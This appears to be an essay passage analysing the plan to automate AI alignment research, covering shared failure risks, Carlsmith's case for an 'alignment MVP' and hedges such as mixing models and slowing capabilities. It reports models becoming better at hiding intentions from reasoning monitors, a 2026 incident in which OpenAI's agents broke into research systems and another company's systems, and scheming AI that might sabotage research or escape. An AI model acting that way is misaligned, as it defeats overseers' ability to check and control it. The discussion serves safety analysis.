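OpenAI hopes to gain safety by layering its defences so that harm would occur only if all of them failed. As with framings, a second defence adds nothing if whatever defeats the first also defeats it.

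One possible common fault is the weakening of OpenAI's main check on its models. Pachocki explains that the company rewards the outcome of a model's reasoning but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. According to OpenAI's evaluations, this check is becoming less reliable for several reasons:

- Models increasingly mix reasoning with tool use and conversation, which developers do have to supervise.
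- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki hopes to strengthen the check, partly by combining it with monitors that read a model's internal activity. If the check fails anyway, OpenAI will lose its main way of checking all the agents, whichever framing they work on.

Shared infrastructure has already caused one widespread interruption. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. All alignment projects that needed the service would have lost it at once. OpenAI did discover this problem, but a false assumption behind a set of reassuring papers might never be noticed.

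### What one independent line is worth

In the earlier cost model, twenty-two independent framings had a 90% chance of at least one success. A 30% chance of a fault that defeats every automated framing cuts this to 63%. (Here each framing has a 10% chance only if the fault is absent. The earlier calculation of shared faults kept each framing's overall chance at 10%.)

A twenty-third automated framing helps only if the fault is absent and the other twenty-two have failed. It adds 0.7 percentage points:

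0.7 × 0.9²² × 0.1 ≈ 0.007

A human-led framing that the fault can't affect helps whenever all the automated ones fail, for whatever reason. With the same 10% chance of success, it adds 3.7 points:

(1 − 0.63) × 0.1 ≈ 0.037

Even a human-led framing with a 2% chance of success would add slightly more than the twenty-third automated framing. A field could therefore reasonably keep a human-led line of research that looks much less promising than its agents' work.

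However, in the earlier model, a human-led framing takes 8 units and an automated one takes 1, so the fair comparison is between one human-led framing and eight additional automated ones.

| Chance of a fault in all automated framings | Chance of success with 22 automated framings | Points gained from 1 more automated framing | Points gained from 8 more automated framings | Points gained from 1 human-led framing |
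|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 81% | 0.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 63% | 0.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

At these prices, the human-led framing is the better choice only if the chance of a shared fault is above about 32%. If human judgement stays expensive, an automated framing still costs 4.5 units, so one human-led framing costs less than two automated ones. The human-led framing is then the better choice if the chance of a shared fault is above about 8%. This second case is closer to what agents can do now.

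Nobody has measured the chance of a shared fault, and people who disagree about it will reasonably choose different portfolios. The calculation also assumes that the human-led research can finish before the deadline and is independent of the agents' work. Independence is a generous assumption if the people leading that research accept the same doubtful theory as the agents.

### Carlsmith's case for the bet

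The best argument for automation compares it with the alternative of having people do all the research. Carlsmith calls this the humans-only path and argues that first building an alignment MVP, a safe AI researcher at the level of top human experts, is the better route:

1. An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, and weaker systems plausibly would too. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
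2. If people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also do it with an MVP's help.
3. People might be able to build an MVP even if they could never align a superintelligence alone.
4. Even if both paths would work, the MVP path is probably faster and more likely to succeed with the same resources.

Carlsmith points out that people already expect AI capabilities to progress this way, with earlier systems helping human programmers build a superintelligence. Building a helper first would make little sense for a simple task like folding laundry, but it makes sense when the task is very hard to do alone, the helper would be very useful, and the helper is much easier to build than the final product.

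The argument also partly answers the charge that relying on automated alignment research is a single bet. By definition, an alignment MVP can do every kind of thinking that alignment research needs. It could speed up work on training methods if those proved to be the answer, or on a theory of agency if the field needed one. Building it would let people delay choosing between framings until they had far more research labour.

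The first step seems sound, but "no harder" could still mean "just as hard". In a 2022 passage quoted by the blogger dmm, OpenAI conceded that the least capable models able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. Carlsmith doubts that most of the difficulty comes so early, because he expects superintelligence to bring problems of its own. If he is right, an MVP is easier to build but leaves more work for later.

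An MVP's help is useful only if people can recognise it. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that effective altruists could not decide in ten years whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, even though both were honest humans. He says people would now have to judge arguments from what he calls aliens, which might be lying. Carlsmith replies that the debate is still young. If it stayed unresolved after far more research, that would cast doubt on top-human-level research in general, including the humans-only path.

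This reply deals with honest disagreement, but a scheming AI would be a worse problem. It might sabotage its research, withhold its best ideas or try to escape. Carlsmith sees three ways round this:

- The first capable research systems might not scheme.
- Developers might detect scheming and prevent it.
- They might get safe work out of schemers by checking it very strictly. He finds this frightening, and more promising for experiments and proofs than for conceptual work.

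In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and expected the first automated researchers to resemble them if timelines were short. That resemblance is less reassuring after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Pachocki notes that the agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but crossed others, which went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. That doesn't amount to scheming, but a developer can't assume that a model that follows one rule will follow the rest.

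The plan also needs every generation of AI to align the next one. If ten such steps each had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole chain would have about a 60% chance. Shared causes of failure are less harmful here than among parallel framings, because if one condition decided the outcome of all ten steps, the chance would stay at 95%. But if that condition failed, people could not rely on a later generation to correct the problem.

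People can reduce this risk by reviewing the work as it appears and stepping in when they find a problem, as long as they find it in time. Carlsmith stresses that building an alignment MVP does not mean handing the research over to it.

The claim that an MVP suits every framing applies to the finished system. Today's agents are much better at some framings than others, so developers have to build the MVP largely with research that agents can already do. If building it first required a new theory of agency, developers would have to find that theory without the MVP's help.

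Carlsmith doubts that they need such a theory first. He asks how much building rockets and nuclear reactors relied on conceptual work that nobody could check by experiment or proof. He also points out that people can predict behaviour they have never tested, as when someone is confident that a friend won't stab them if handed a knife. These are good reasons not to dismiss experimental research, but weaker reasons to trust it alone, since people know far more about their friends than about a new kind of mind.

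### Is it unwise to bank on anything else?

Carlsmith considers several ways the alignment problem might be solved without automating alignment research, but thinks it would be unwise to rely on any of them. The problem might be easy enough for a few people to solve quickly, or powerful AI might take much longer to arrive than expected. Governments might hold back AI development worldwide for many years. Developers might also use AI to speed up the development of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. Emulated researchers could have human values, work fast and be copied.

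Relying on automation may still be unwise. One critic argues that the companies' plans can be rejected without a detailed theory of alignment, because the companies face a problem of unknown difficulty, plan to solve it with a technique nobody has ever used, and could cause a catastrophe if they fail. The critic compares them to NASA planning a moon landing before anyone has invented metalworking, and being reassured by its progress from maple rockets to oak ones.

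The critic has more sympathy for a company that builds superintelligence this way because a rival would otherwise do it even less safely, but still thinks the company is wrong. In the critic's view, it should admit that its plan is unacceptably dangerous and support a global halt. The critic argues that companies, by hiding the difficulty, reduce the chance of coordination that could make the gamble unnecessary.

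Pachocki partly makes such an admission in his essay. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. But he doesn't call for a halt that lasts until somebody can prove that superintelligence is safe.

The critic is right that Carlsmith's comparison can't justify building superintelligence. It shows at most that research with an alignment MVP is better than research by people alone, if somebody is going to build very powerful AI anyway. Carlsmith doesn't treat it as a reason to hurry, and calls restraint on capabilities extremely important even if automation succeeds. He also accepts that the idea could give companies an excuse for dangerous development, or make people complacent about the work that humans still need to do. He responds to the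 first worry by proposing to judge the plan on its merits and find other ways to limit the misuse.

### Hedges and what they cover

Several policies could protect a field that relies on automation, but each leaves some shared failures uncovered.

| Hedge | A fault in one family of models | AI that nobody can trust | Mistaken reviewers or assumptions | Too little time or labour for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
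| Buying AI labour at the decisive moment | Only if the buyer mixes models | No | Partly, with separate reviewers | Labour, but not time |
| Doing now what AI will do worst then | Yes, for finished work | Yes, for finished work | Only if the assumptions differ | Yes, for slow work |
| Using models of different origin | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keeping human-led lines | Yes | Yes | Only if the assumptions differ | No |
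| Slowing capabilities | Only if people notice the fault | Only if people notice | Only if people use the time to look | Yes |

Cotra discussed the first hedge with 80,000 Hours as a plan for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The funder could keep billions of dollars ready and spend them very quickly on AI labour once AI began to automate AI research. At the time, more than 80% of its grant money paid human salaries. Cotra thought that within a few years AI might do better work than most of the people Open Philanthropy funded, and that most of the money should then go to AI.

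The funder would have to prepare, and Cotra suggested regularly testing whether AI could do its grantees' work and tracking the share of spending that went to AI. It would also need a faster way to make large decisions. A junior employee usually proposed a grant, which then passed through two to four layers of approval, and nobody would want to commit a billion dollars that way. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that donors might hesitate for fear of wasting $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra also worried that AI might become excellent at technical safety research while remaining poor at grantmaking, so the funder's own staff would not notice that it was time to act.

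This hedge addresses the failure Cotra considers most likely, that companies will move too little of their AI labour to safety. An outside funder could also choose neglected framings and hire its own reviewers. But it would probably buy access to the same models the companies use, so a fault in those models would affect its projects too. Cotra also suggested favouring mathematical safety research if AI becomes very good at mathematics. That would buy more research for the money, but it would make the field more dependent on what AI does well.

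**Doing the slow work early.** Cotra's other hedge is to work now on whatever AI will be worst at when the decisive moment comes. Her examples include physical infrastructure and social consensus. A US-China treaty to slow AI progress, for instance, may need years of discussion before governments seriously consider it, even if AI could draft the text quickly.

Work that people finish early doesn't depend on the honesty of a later AI. But they may spend years on something that slightly better AI would have made much easier, a risk Carlsmith raises about premature effort in general. If they leave AI to complete an unfinished theory, they bring back part of the shared risk.

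**Mixing models.** A laboratory could divide its framings between models from different developers. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that defeats every AI-run framing. If that fault is absent, each family of models has an independent 12.5% chance of a fault that defeats all its framings, so each family's total chance of failing completely is still 30%. Splitting the twenty-two framings evenly between two families raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 67%. That gain is slightly larger than adding a human-led framing would give, and it requires no extra framings.

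Mixing models from different families helps less the more faults they share, and they may share many because they learn from much of the same text. Different models' answers to open-ended questions are also more alike than different people's answers. Mixing models doesn't remove an assumption that the laboratory's managers impose on all of them. It would help more if different reviewers checked each family's work.

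A line of research led by people protects against faulty or dishonest AI only if those people do the important thinking themselves. That may be hard to arrange at a company such as OpenAI, where the median researcher uses agents every day. People who rely on an agent to write their code can still check it against known results, but if the agent also summarises the literature and interprets the data, its mistakes can spread to the human-led line. Such a line is most valuable when its leaders doubt an assumption behind the automated lines.

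**Slowing capabilities.** A slowdown gives every other hedge more time. Cotra prefers to treat it as a matter of degree. By default, nearly all AI labour at the decisive moment would go into making AI more capable. A complete pause would reduce that share to zero, but society could choose any share in between and put the rest into alignment and defence. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for ten years and then restart, because that could bring a sudden jump.

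Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a joint statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish proposals on the pace of AI or explain why it decided not to.

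A slowdown is the only one of these hedges that still helps if every line of research fails, because it lets people hold off building the dangerous system. Carlsmith points out that automated research could help even in that case, by producing evidence of danger that persuades governments and companies to hold back. But people have to know that the research has failed, and they will see no reason to slow down if the agents, the reviewers and the researchers on the human-led lines all accept the same reassuring mistake.
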